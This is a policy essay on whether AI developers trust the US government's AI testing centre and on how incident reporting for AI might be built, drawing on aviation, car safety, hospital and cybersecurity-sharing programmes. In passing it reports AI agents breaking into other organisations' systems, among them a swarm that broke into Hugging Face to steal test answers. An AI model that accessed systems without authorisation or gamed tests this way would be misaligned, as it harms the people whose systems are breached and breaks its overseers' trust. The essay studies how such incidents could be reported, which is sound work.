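In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He lost the job after four days, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026) to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The Washington Post reported that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). The department's explanation, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), was that officials had picked somebody else while Burns was still going through onboarding.

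If the Post is right, the White House turned away someone with inside knowledge of frontier models because of a grudge against that person's former employer, Anthropic. A more respectable reason to hesitate is that OpenAI and Google might not want a recent Anthropic employee to examine their unreleased models.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The director of NIST took over as acting head. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported that critics feared politics would now affect the centre's findings, while others thought that being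 closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

The move also brings CAISI closer to officials whom a developer might not want to read its reports. In October Trump set up a White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists among its members Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI ten days later. There is no sign that CAISI has passed either of them anything from a developer. But a company that was willing to share material with engineers at a measurement agency may be less willing to share it with White House officials.

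Since no statute establishes CAISI permanently, an administration can rename, redirect or shrink it without asking Congress. The information it has collected outlasts the promises attached to it. The Trump administration, for instance, renegotiated OpenAI's and Anthropic's original agreements within two years. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that conditions for approving models could also drift. One administration might ask whether a model helps users build cyber weapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The institute objects to mandatory approval and recommends CAISI's voluntary evaluations instead.

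### Early access as a weapon

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has warned that the government could use early access to models against firms in conflict with the administration. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), he also objects to the secrecy of the August testing framework. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the scheme amounts to licensing. Like Londoño, it fears misuse of government power, arguing that a secret framework under a president with a history of retaliation gives the White House dangerous power over the industry.

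The White House does not appear to have answered Londoño directly. It defends flexible arrangements in general, but a company on bad terms with the administration could fear flexibility more than fixed rules, because officials with wide discretion could spend the full 30 days on one developer's model and a week on another's, and nobody outside would know.

Yet the two government actions that hurt Anthropic most did not depend on early access. The Pentagon acted because of a contract dispute, and the June directive followed a tip from another company about a model already on sale. The government could have done both even if Anthropic had refused all testing. Staying out therefore offers little protection, although joining does give officials some extra ways to hurt a company, such as delays or leaks.

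### Why companies took part anyway

Distrust of the government does not appear to keep companies out of voluntary programmes. Anthropic had reason to leave, but it kept its testing agreement with CAISI and signed the September accord four days after losing in the appeals court. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their own testing agreements in May, when the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was already well known.

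Pressure is the most obvious explanation. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the June directive told Axios. A company that fears the government has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, so distrust can make a company more likely to sign. The timing of Anthropic's June commitments fits this explanation well. But such pressure cannot explain the company's original agreement of August 2024, which it made long before the dispute and under a different president.

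Government testing also benefits developers. When Anthropic needed to convince customers that Fable was safe, it could quote CAISI's opinion of the safeguards, which carried more weight than its own. And government testers may have access to classified information about threats, which a private company lacks.

Anthropic may also believe in testing. Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. Even while protesting against the shutdown, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it followed a fair and transparent process set out in law. Not all of its rivals have been as enthusiastic, so belief in testing probably explains more about Anthropic than about xAI or Meta.

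Anthropic probably joined because of its beliefs and the benefits, and then pressure probably made leaving unattractive and pushed it to promise more. The company also seems to distinguish between parts of the government. It fought the Pentagon in two courts while it worked with CAISI and while, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos. That distinction gets harder to maintain as the White House takes closer control of CAISI.

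### Whether distrust affects what companies share

No published survey appears to ask AI developers whether they trust the agencies that test their models, or whether this affects what information they hand over. The closest research is on tax, where studies have tried to separate willing cooperation from grudging cooperation. In *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations* (2019), Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues asked 14,509 people to imagine a country whose tax authority was either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and either powerful or weak. People said they were more inclined to pay when the authority was trustworthy, and also when it was powerful. Voluntary compliance was highest with trustworthy authorities, and compliance out of obligation was highest with powerful ones. Trust made less difference when the authority was powerful.

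*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) found some evidence that Australian nursing homes complied better with care standards after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

Neither study examined a voluntary programme. The first measured intentions in an imaginary country, and the second was more about inspectors' trust in managers than the reverse. But the difference between willing and enforced compliance probably still matters for AI, because CAISI cannot easily tell whether a developer's engineers have left out an awkward result from their own tests. Tax inspectors, by comparison, can check a return against bank records. Pressure can get a company to sign an agreement and provide its model, but the government depends on the company's goodwill to learn of awkward results.

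A distrustful developer would therefore be more likely to stay but share less than to leave. It might deliver models late or answer the testers' questions through lawyers. It could also share more with UK AISI than with CAISI, since both test its models but only CAISI belongs to a government that has tried to blacklist an American developer.

Since June, however, Anthropic has publicly promised testers earlier access and more help. Outsiders can't tell whether it has kept those promises, because CAISI doesn't publish when it receives models or in what form. CAISI could release combined figures for all developers, such as the average number of days between delivery and launch, and the share of models delivered without safeguards. If those figures fell after a public clash like the one in June while every company stayed signed up, that would be good evidence that distrust leads companies to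 share less.

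## Reporting to a body that cannot punish

A company that distrusts its regulator may still be willing to confide in an independent recipient, a body that collects reports but cannot punish those who make them. American aviation has had one since 1976. The aviation regulator asked for it after trying to collect the same reports itself and getting very few.

### The regulator's own programme

For decades, pilots mostly told each other about their near misses. In the late 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked them to report near mid-air collisions and promised not to punish those who did. Few responded, because they didn't trust the promise, according to *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether nuclear power could copy aviation's methods.

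On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but there was no established way to warn other airlines.

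The FAA launched its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in May 1975. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who promptly reported an incident, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that it also promised not to use a report against the person who sent it. But the FAA still wrote the rules and punished pilots for breaking them, and pilots stayed wary.

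That August the FAA signed an agreement with NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which studied human error and had no authority over pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, and the FAA agreed to fund it. In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

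Pilots had a waiver under both programmes, so the change in who received the reports probably explains much of the difference. But NASA also gave pilots, controllers and the rest of the industry seats on an advisory committee from the start. NASA's *ASRS* attributes much of the system's acceptance to committee members, who promoted it to their unions and associations.

### One report from filing to publication

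Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy Californian airport. The controller had told Accascina to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. Nothing happened, but Accascina reported the mistake to ASRS, according to CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*.

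NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard describe how the system handles such a report:

1. The pilot sends in a form, online or by post. A strip at the top has the pilot's contact details, and the rest describes the event.
2. NASA stamps the date on it, and two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA forwards it to the Justice Department with the pilot's name still attached. Reports of accidents go, also with the name, to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA does not tell the FAA about ordinary breaches of aviation rules.
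3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without identifying the pilot.
4. An analyst may telephone the pilot for more detail, but may not contact anyone else to check the story.
5. NASA returns the stamped strip to the pilot as proof of filing and deletes its own record of the pilot's name and address.
6. An analyst removes the names of people and companies and any aircraft numbers from the text. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

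Once NASA has returned the strip, it can't reveal who made the report, because it no longer knows. In 1983 Finlayson and Ims found no known breach of confidentiality in more than 32,000 reports.

ASRS shares the lessons with the public through its database, research studies and a monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, which prints extracts from reports. It has no power to order changes, but in 2023 its notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport led the airport to promise a bigger painted "X", closer to the runway edge.

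Reynard describes NASA sending each reporter a letter of thanks, new forms and the latest newsletter along with the strip, on the theory that people stop reporting when they see no result. Lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting in the Australian hospital survey, which suggests that NASA was right.

### The waiver of penalties

The strip also protects the pilot from the FAA. Suppose a controller had noticed Accascina's mistake and told the FAA. It could still have investigated and recorded a violation, but it would not have imposed a fine or suspended the pilot's licence if all of these conditions held:

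- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot had sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when the pilot learned of it or should have.

The pilot needs to show the strip only if the FAA hears about the violation from somebody else. The report itself can't start a case, because NASA doesn't pass it on and the FAA has promised not to use it. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore risks almost nothing by reporting it.

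Reynard, who ran ASRS for NASA, distinguishes use immunity, the promise not to use a report, from transactional immunity, the waiver of penalties. In 1979 the FAA wrote use immunity into its regulations, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. It also narrowed the waiver that year, after a dispute over whether people who reported should get one at all. Reynard thought that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

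Reynard thinks a reporting system might conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but not without use immunity, a promise limiting how officials may use a report. For AI, the lack of that promise is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of a waiver.

### Fifty years of reports

The table gives the running total of reports, taken from NASA documents including a briefing (NASA, 2016) and the anniversary issue of CALLBACK, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026).

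| Date | Reports received since 1976 |
|---|---|
| After the first quarter of operation | 1,464 |
| About 1995 | Over 297,000 |
| Early 2001 | 500,000 |
| Mid-2016 | 1,369,649 |
| December 2023 | 2,068,784 |
| April 2026 | Over 2.3 million |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days, 2,568 in March 1996 (NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons*) and 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports. The rest came from private pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and others.

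This growth only partly reflects trust. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the total also depends on how much people fly. Filing online is easier than posting a form, and ASRS now receives reports electronically from airlines' internal programmes. Some pilots report mainly to get the waiver, although the FAA says this is increasingly the exception. Nobody knows what share of incidents goes unreported.

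Still, Reynard found that more than 70% of reports admitted human error. The system was also cheap, at about $1.5 million a year in the early 1980s, or just under $300 a report. In 1982 its advisory committee checked a sample of 353 reports and judged 97.7% of them relevant to safety, though the committee was not disinterested, having helped to shape the system. There is no comparable figure for accidents prevented. Reynard thought it reasonable to believe that ASRS had saved lives, but acknowledged that nobody can document the accidents it prevented.

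### Carmakers and MITRE

ASRS takes reports from individuals, whereas most reports of AI failures would come from companies. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a better comparison in that respect. Carmakers in PARTS pool data on driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking. They send the data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, rather than to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA and MITRE launched the partnership in 2018.

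Six carmakers took part in the pilot. Mazda and Subaru had joined by January 2021, according to MITRE's *Partnership to Improve Safety on America's Roads Expands* (2021), and ExecutiveBiz reported that the eight members held 70% of the American market in 2019. By mid-2025 there were 11 members, with nearly 80% of the market. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* now lists 13 carmakers that have contributed data, including Tesla and Volkswagen, and puts the participants' share of new vehicle sales at about 90%.

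All members see the combined, anonymised results, and each carmaker also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the group. NHTSA sees only the combined results, not any individual company's data, according to MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025). The government pays the whole cost, but NHTSA has one vote, like every carmaker. Decisions must be unanimous, and members can leave at any time.

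Take-up is impressive, but the carmakers have not had to reveal much that could embarrass them. For a study completed in January 2025, they told MITRE which driver-assistance features 98 million vehicles had, while the crash data came from police records. The main finding, that automatic emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%, was favourable to the companies that sell it. Studies also require consensus, so any carmaker can block one it doesn't like.

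Carmakers have been much less forthcoming about defects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how manufacturers denied defects and gave misleading answers when NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was vague about which documents they had to hand over. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems NHTSA had identified. NHTSA was demanding evidence against the companies, so the contrast supports using an independent recipient. But it may also mean that companies share data readily when the data are harmless.

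PARTS has few members compared with aviation programmes, and an AI programme would have fewer still. Combining results does less to conceal each company's figures in a small group, because each member can subtract its own figures from the total. If only two developers contributed, each could work out the other's figures exactly.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The AI proposal closest to ASRS came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations. The alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had roughly two dozen founding members and more than 120 members a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

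On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software and now runs the alliance, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting.

Companies would report to SAFE, a proposed working group with independent governance. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says no single vendor or part of the industry should control its findings. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

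Members would have to report an AI system that accessed someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. A company would have to report an incident even if it had thought the environment was simulated. That rule would have covered Anthropic's break-ins, which happened because a supposedly isolated test had an internet connection.

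The draft sets these deadlines:

- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for notifying customers of a credible data exposure.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
- They provide an update on their fixes within 90 days.

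Anthropic would have met the four-day deadline in July, because it published its findings on the fourth business day after its review found the incidents. OpenAI would probably have missed the deadline if the agents' edits counted as unauthorised access, because it knew about the German wiki for weeks before Reuters revealed it.

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table uses them to compare SAFE with ASRS.

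| Design choice | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to a public research agency | Organisations, to a working group of an industry alliance |
| Type of incident | Aviation safety | Security incidents involving AI |
| How serious | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Actual break-ins and certain near misses |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, but members agree to report |
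| Anonymity | Confidential, then de-identified | Confidential first report, then usually a public account |
| What follows | Alerts, public database, newsletter | Analysis, recommended controls, update on fixes |

SAFE has no legal safe harbour, because a private alliance can't waive penalties on a government's behalf or promise that a regulator will ignore what its members disclose. Members would also have to preserve the AI system's prompts, logs of its actions and details of its permissions. Investigators need that evidence, but anyone suing the company would need it too.

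The draft also does little to protect a company's reputation. ASRS publishes the lesson without the pilot's name, whereas SAFE expects the company to publish its own account within a month. In the cost model, q, the chance that a report becomes public, would often be close to 1 for a report to SAFE.

SAFE's backers are counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But the industry mostly shares information about other people's attacks, while a developer reporting under SAFE would be describing an attack by its own system.

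Most of the companies with the most to report have not joined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were absent in August. By 9 October Microsoft had joined, but those three and Meta had not, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

When asked why OpenAI was not a member, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He did not say whether OpenAI was one of them. He also acknowledged that some companies would ask whether sharing with rivals was in their interest.

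Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may prefer to set up their own body. In September they were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, independent of government, and hoped to open it by early 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed by ETV Bharat. It would mainly set practical standards for the companies' public safety commitments, and they had not decided whether it should evaluate models itself. The report does not mention collecting incident reports.

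The alliance was still adding members in October, when the software company GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it had joined. But there appears to be no public report that SAFE has adopted final rules or been notified of any incident.

### A reporting hub at NIST

Accascina's main objection to SAFE is that it has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. Some members of Congress have proposed giving that role to NIST, which houses CAISI. Wei and Heim cite two 2024 bills that proposed creating or exploring a voluntary reporting system there, one from Senators Warner and Tillis and one from Representative Ross, but neither became law.

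The case for choosing NIST is much the same as the FAA's case for choosing NASA. NIST can't fine a developer, so a company can describe a failure without admitting it to the body that would punish it. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports because a long list of failures would make them look bad. NIST would have less reason to worry about that. CAISI's staff also already know how to test frontier models.

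Wei and Heim also looked at reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, medicine and pesticides. They found few systems that aimed both to learn from failures and to hold somebody responsible for them, because the threat of punishment makes people less candid, and that makes it harder to learn from what they report. One solution is to run separate systems, with compulsory reports of serious harm to a regulator and voluntary reports of near misses to somebody else.

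Near misses matter because they are common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system that collected only reports of major harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

NIST is less independent than NASA. NASA is outside the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. The planned transfer of senior CAISI officials to the White House would weaken the separation further. NIST's lack of power to punish gives a developer little reassurance if NIST's superiors can punish it and can ask to see its reports.

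A hub at NIST would therefore need every agency that might want to use the reports, including the Federal Trade Commission and the export-control office, to make a version of the FAA's 1979 promise. The FAA was the regulator pilots feared most, so its promise alone removed most of their fear of reporting. An AI developer also has to consider state officials, private plaintiffs and the European Commission, and NIST could not bind any of them.

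Protecting those who report doesn't necessarily require an act of Congress. NASA lists only notices, an FAA regulation and FAA policies as governing confidentiality and immunity in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has lasted for 50 years. But pilots have had decades to see the government keep its word, and a new programme for AI companies would start without that record.

### How far the aviation model fits AI

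The waiver attracts pilots because the FAA punishes them personally and has a good chance of hearing about their mistakes from somebody else. Suppose a pilot strays into the wrong airspace and thinks there is a 30% chance that a controller noticed, and a suspended licence would cost the pilot $20,000. With these invented figures, filling in a form gets the pilot a waiver worth $6,000.

An AI developer gets less from the same offer. If it faces a $50 million fine but only a 2% chance that anyone will discover the failure, the waiver is worth $1 million, no more than the cost of writing the report in the earlier example. The developer's engineers have no licence to lose, so the waiver gives them no personal reason to report.

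In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, wrote that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without a report, but nobody has a similar view of what AI companies' agents are doing. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

Outsiders sometimes notice, as Hugging Face did, but two of Claude's victims did not know until Anthropic told them. A developer may also have a fair idea of which victims are likely to notice.

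It is also much harder to hide who made a report. Finlayson and Ims saw this problem in nuclear power. There were 75 operating plants in 1983, compared with tens of thousands of flights a day, so a description of an event could easily reveal which plant it came from. There are six major American AI developers, and a report about a swarm of agents that broke into a model-sharing platform to steal test answers would identify OpenAI even with every name removed.

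Nuclear power also resembles AI in that the regulator usually punished the company that ran a plant rather than the operator who made the mistake. A waiver for individuals would therefore have had little appeal. Finlayson and Ims still recommended that an independent body receive the reports, but suggested extending limited immunity to the plants and their owners. They also proposed giving a plant more protection when its staff reported more, so that managers would have a reason to encourage reporting.

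Finlayson and Ims wanted operators to be able to report without going through their managers. An industry body was developing a system that would send each report up the plant's chain of command first, and they expected self-interest and diplomacy to smooth away the "abrasive edges of fact" at every step. SAFE would have the same weakness. Pilots can report to ASRS without asking their airline, but SAFE's reports would come from companies, whose lawyers would presumably read them first.

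Wei and Heim are also unsure that ASRS suits AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information, and AI can cause harm in many industries at once. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. NASA also runs a version of ASRS for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, so independence does not guarantee that companies will join.

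SAFE's designers may also have copied the wrong part of aviation. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on ASRS and compared an agent's logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. But ASRS passes accident reports to the NTSB, with the names attached, and doesn't investigate accidents or examine flight recorders itself. Under those rules, ASRS probably wouldn't have protected reports of the Hugging Face break-in, because it would have counted as either an accident or a possible crime.

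The NTSB may be a better model for serious break-outs. It has no regulatory power, and it investigates accidents openly, so it doesn't depend on hiding who was involved. Wei and Heim note that access to information about the incident gives companies a reason to take part in its investigations. A similar body for AI could examine the few cases where everyone would know who was involved anyway.

An ASRS-style system would then handle near misses, where a developer could describe a weakness in its monitoring without describing a well-known incident. These reports would be easier to anonymise, especially if smaller developers and companies that only use AI agents also submitted them. But as in the earlier cost model, a waiver is worth almost nothing for a near miss, so companies would need some other reason to report.

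## Keeping shared information confidential

NASA protects pilots who send it safety reports by deleting their names. An AI programme would often have to keep the company's name, because understanding how a model failed might take months of follow-up questions. It would then depend on confidentiality, meaning that the recipient knows who sent a report but must not reveal it.

### How a report can get out

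If a developer sends CAISI an account of a break-out under a nondisclosure agreement, CAISI's staff can't show it to a rival developer. But a newspaper can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records. Someone suing the developer can ask a court to order its release, and the Federal Trade Commission can ask CAISI for a copy. An official could also leak it in breach of the agreement.

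| Route | What blocks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records request | An exemption in law for that kind of report | A court or another agency can still demand it |
| Court demand | Legal privilege | The other side can use evidence from elsewhere |
| Transfer to an enforcement agency | A legal limit on how officials may use the report | The agency can open a case on other evidence |
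| Leak to a rival | Nondisclosure terms, penalties for leaking, computer security | People who know the industry can guess |

These legal protections can't replace one another. An exemption from public-records law doesn't stop a court from demanding a document, and a privilege in court doesn't necessarily stop one agency from reading documents that another already holds.

Federal law already exempts confidential business information from public-records requests. But officials have to decide whether each document qualifies, and a requester can challenge their decision in court, so a company can't be sure of the outcome when it reports. An exemption written for a particular kind of report removes most of that doubt. An agency can promise not to use reports for enforcement, as the FAA did for pilots, but it can't create a privilege that binds the courts, which usually takes a statute.

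### The patient safety law

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals voluntarily send accounts of their errors to a patient safety organisation, a private body that analyses them and advises its members. To ease hospitals' fear of lawsuits, Congress made what it called "patient safety work product" privileged and exempted it from public-records requests.

A federal appeals court set out the definition in the Eleventh Circuit's *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024). The privilege covers:

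- material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and actually sends to it;
- material that the organisation itself develops;
- material that reveals the deliberations or analysis within the hospital's own system for gathering such information.

The confidentiality protection does not cover medical records, bills or anything the hospital keeps separately from that system. A hospital can't make an ordinary record secret by sending someone a copy, and it must still file any report that state law requires.

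In December 2025 Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that a patient who sued after falling during a hospital stay could have the hospital's incident report, which state rules required, but not its analysis of the fall's root cause. According to Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports*, the analysis stays secret even where it contains facts that the patient can't get from the medical record.

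### Why many hospitals stayed out

For its report *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) surveyed a random sample of 600 hospitals about the patient safety organisation programme, and 474 replied. A decade after the programme began operating, 59% of hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these, 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining, but slightly more (87%) said the same of the chance to learn from the organisation's analysis.

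Hospitals that had not joined gave these reasons, and could choose several:

| Factor in the decision not to join | Share of non-members |
|---|---|
| The programme duplicates other safety work | 97% |
| Workload | 87% |
| Uncertainty about the legal protections | Nearly 75% |
| Lack of value | 67% |
| Unfamiliarity with the programme | 61% |

Doubts about the law therefore mattered to most non-members, but duplication and workload mattered to even more. The two problems are connected because the privilege doesn't excuse a hospital from its other reporting duties, so a hospital that joins has to file reports on top of the compulsory ones.

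Nearly all members (97%) found the arrangement valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped prevent further events. These figures reflect the opinions of hospitals that chose to join and do not measure harm. Members also described benefiting from safe tables, confidential meetings held by some organisations where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong without needing a written report. One organisation told HHS OIG that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them, and that people who hesitate to submit an adverse event will still talk about it there.

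### How the courts made the privilege uncertain

Hospitals had reason to doubt the protections. An Illinois appeals court upheld them for pharmacy incident reports in 2012, but Kentucky's Supreme Court refused in 2014 to protect reports that a hospital had to make under state law. Florida's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2017, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear either case. One patient safety organisation said some Florida hospitals had stopped reporting or never started because they weren't sure what the law protected.

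The health department tried to clear this up in 2016 with guidance that seemed to protect only documents a hospital prepared solely for a patient safety organisation. This created a new problem because hospitals that investigate errors usually want to use the results themselves.

The question reached the Eleventh Circuit after a hospital dismissed a surgeon who had made errors. The surgeon sued and asked for the hospital's files on other surgeons who had made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered the hospital to hand over the files because it used them for more than one purpose. The appeals court overturned that order in 2024. It found no "sole purpose" test in the Act, and noted that the department's guidance contradicted its own binding rule of 2008. A Florida hospital may now have protection in federal court that it can't count on in state court.

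State courts still disagree about which hospital reports are protected from disclosure. In 2026 a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to release its reports because it had not proved that a patient safety organisation had received and reviewed them. Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) points out that the hospital had relied on the part of the definition of protected material that covers internal deliberations, which doesn't require either step.

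Pennsylvania's Superior Court has ruled both for and against applying the federal patient safety privilege. In 2020 it refused to protect a root cause analysis even though a hospital director stated that the hospital had sent it to its patient safety organisation, according to Carlton Fields. Barley Snyder's *Superior Court Embraces Breadth of Federal Patient Safety Privilege* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court overruled a trial judge who had denied the privilege for three documents.

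A hospital has to decide how candid to be in the analysis years before a judge decides whether the privilege applies. More than 20 years after Congress passed the Act, hospital lawyers still can't say for certain how the judge will rule.

### Mistrust of the national database

Congress also wanted a national database of medical errors. A contractor removes identifying details from each report before it enters the database, and no health agency can see the originals. Yet HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) reports that some hospitals fear the Department of Health and Human Services will punish them for the events they share.

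In 2022, only three of the 44 organisations that reported working with hospitals sent any reports to the database. It received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation says it collects 500,000 a year. Mistrust is part of the reason, but the database also accepts only one data format, which about half of the organisations don't use, so they would have to pay to convert their data. Experts told HHS OIG that organisations got back mostly broad trends, which were of little use to hospitals.

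### The cybersecurity sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects a less embarrassing kind of information. Companies use it to share technical signs of an attack, such as a method for getting past a security control, and ways to block it. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists its main protections:

- protection from lawsuits over the sharing;
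- limits on disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act;
- protection from antitrust law, so that competitors can exchange warnings;
- limits on how regulators may use the information.

A company that shares a document also keeps any evidentiary privilege it already had, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). This protection is weaker than the hospitals', which creates a new privilege.

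On paper, the law addresses the risks from public-records requests, regulators and rivals, and much of the risk of being sued. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security set up a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, to pass the information between companies and government in real time. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), established in 2018, manages it. The figures come from a 2025 report by the department's inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

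| Year | Participants | Of which outside the federal government | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the legal protections remained in force. The recovery in items shared depended largely on one cybersecurity company, which joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. The earlier collapse was also largely due to one participant, a federal body that had shared about 9 million items. It stopped sharing, citing what FedScoop described as "unspecified security concerns" about moving its data into the system.

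DHS OIG blames weak outreach, because the agency had no finished plan for recruiting or keeping participants. That may be right, but inspectors learned little from participants, since only ten of the 135 they approached replied. The companies they interviewed found the service useful, which is unsurprising because those companies were still using it.

IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), by the intelligence community's inspector general and six others, suggests further reasons. The Commerce Department complained that many items lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. The Energy Department described companies worn out by the volume of items. The Justice Department found that some companies still thought cooperating with law enforcement could bring regulatory trouble and sharing information could raise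 antitrust problems, although the law had explicitly addressed the antitrust concern for a decade.

Senior prosecutors told the inspectors they couldn't recall ever using information shared under the law as evidence. That should reassure companies, but the Justice Department doesn't track such use, so it has no figures to show them.

The service's decline doesn't prove that companies share less overall. Part of the Treasury, for instance, got its indicators from a commercial supplier instead, and the inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved across government in 2023 and 2024.

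### What happened when the law lapsed

The law expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress didn't revive it until 12 November. For six weeks, companies that shared information had no assurance of protection. If companies had been sharing because of the protections, they should have shared much less during those weeks.

Accounts conflict on how the lapse in CISA 2015 affected information sharing. About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). An opinion article in CyberScoop (2025) claimed that the volume shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, but cited only "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners. Computer Weekly's *US punts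 renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the effect had been limited.

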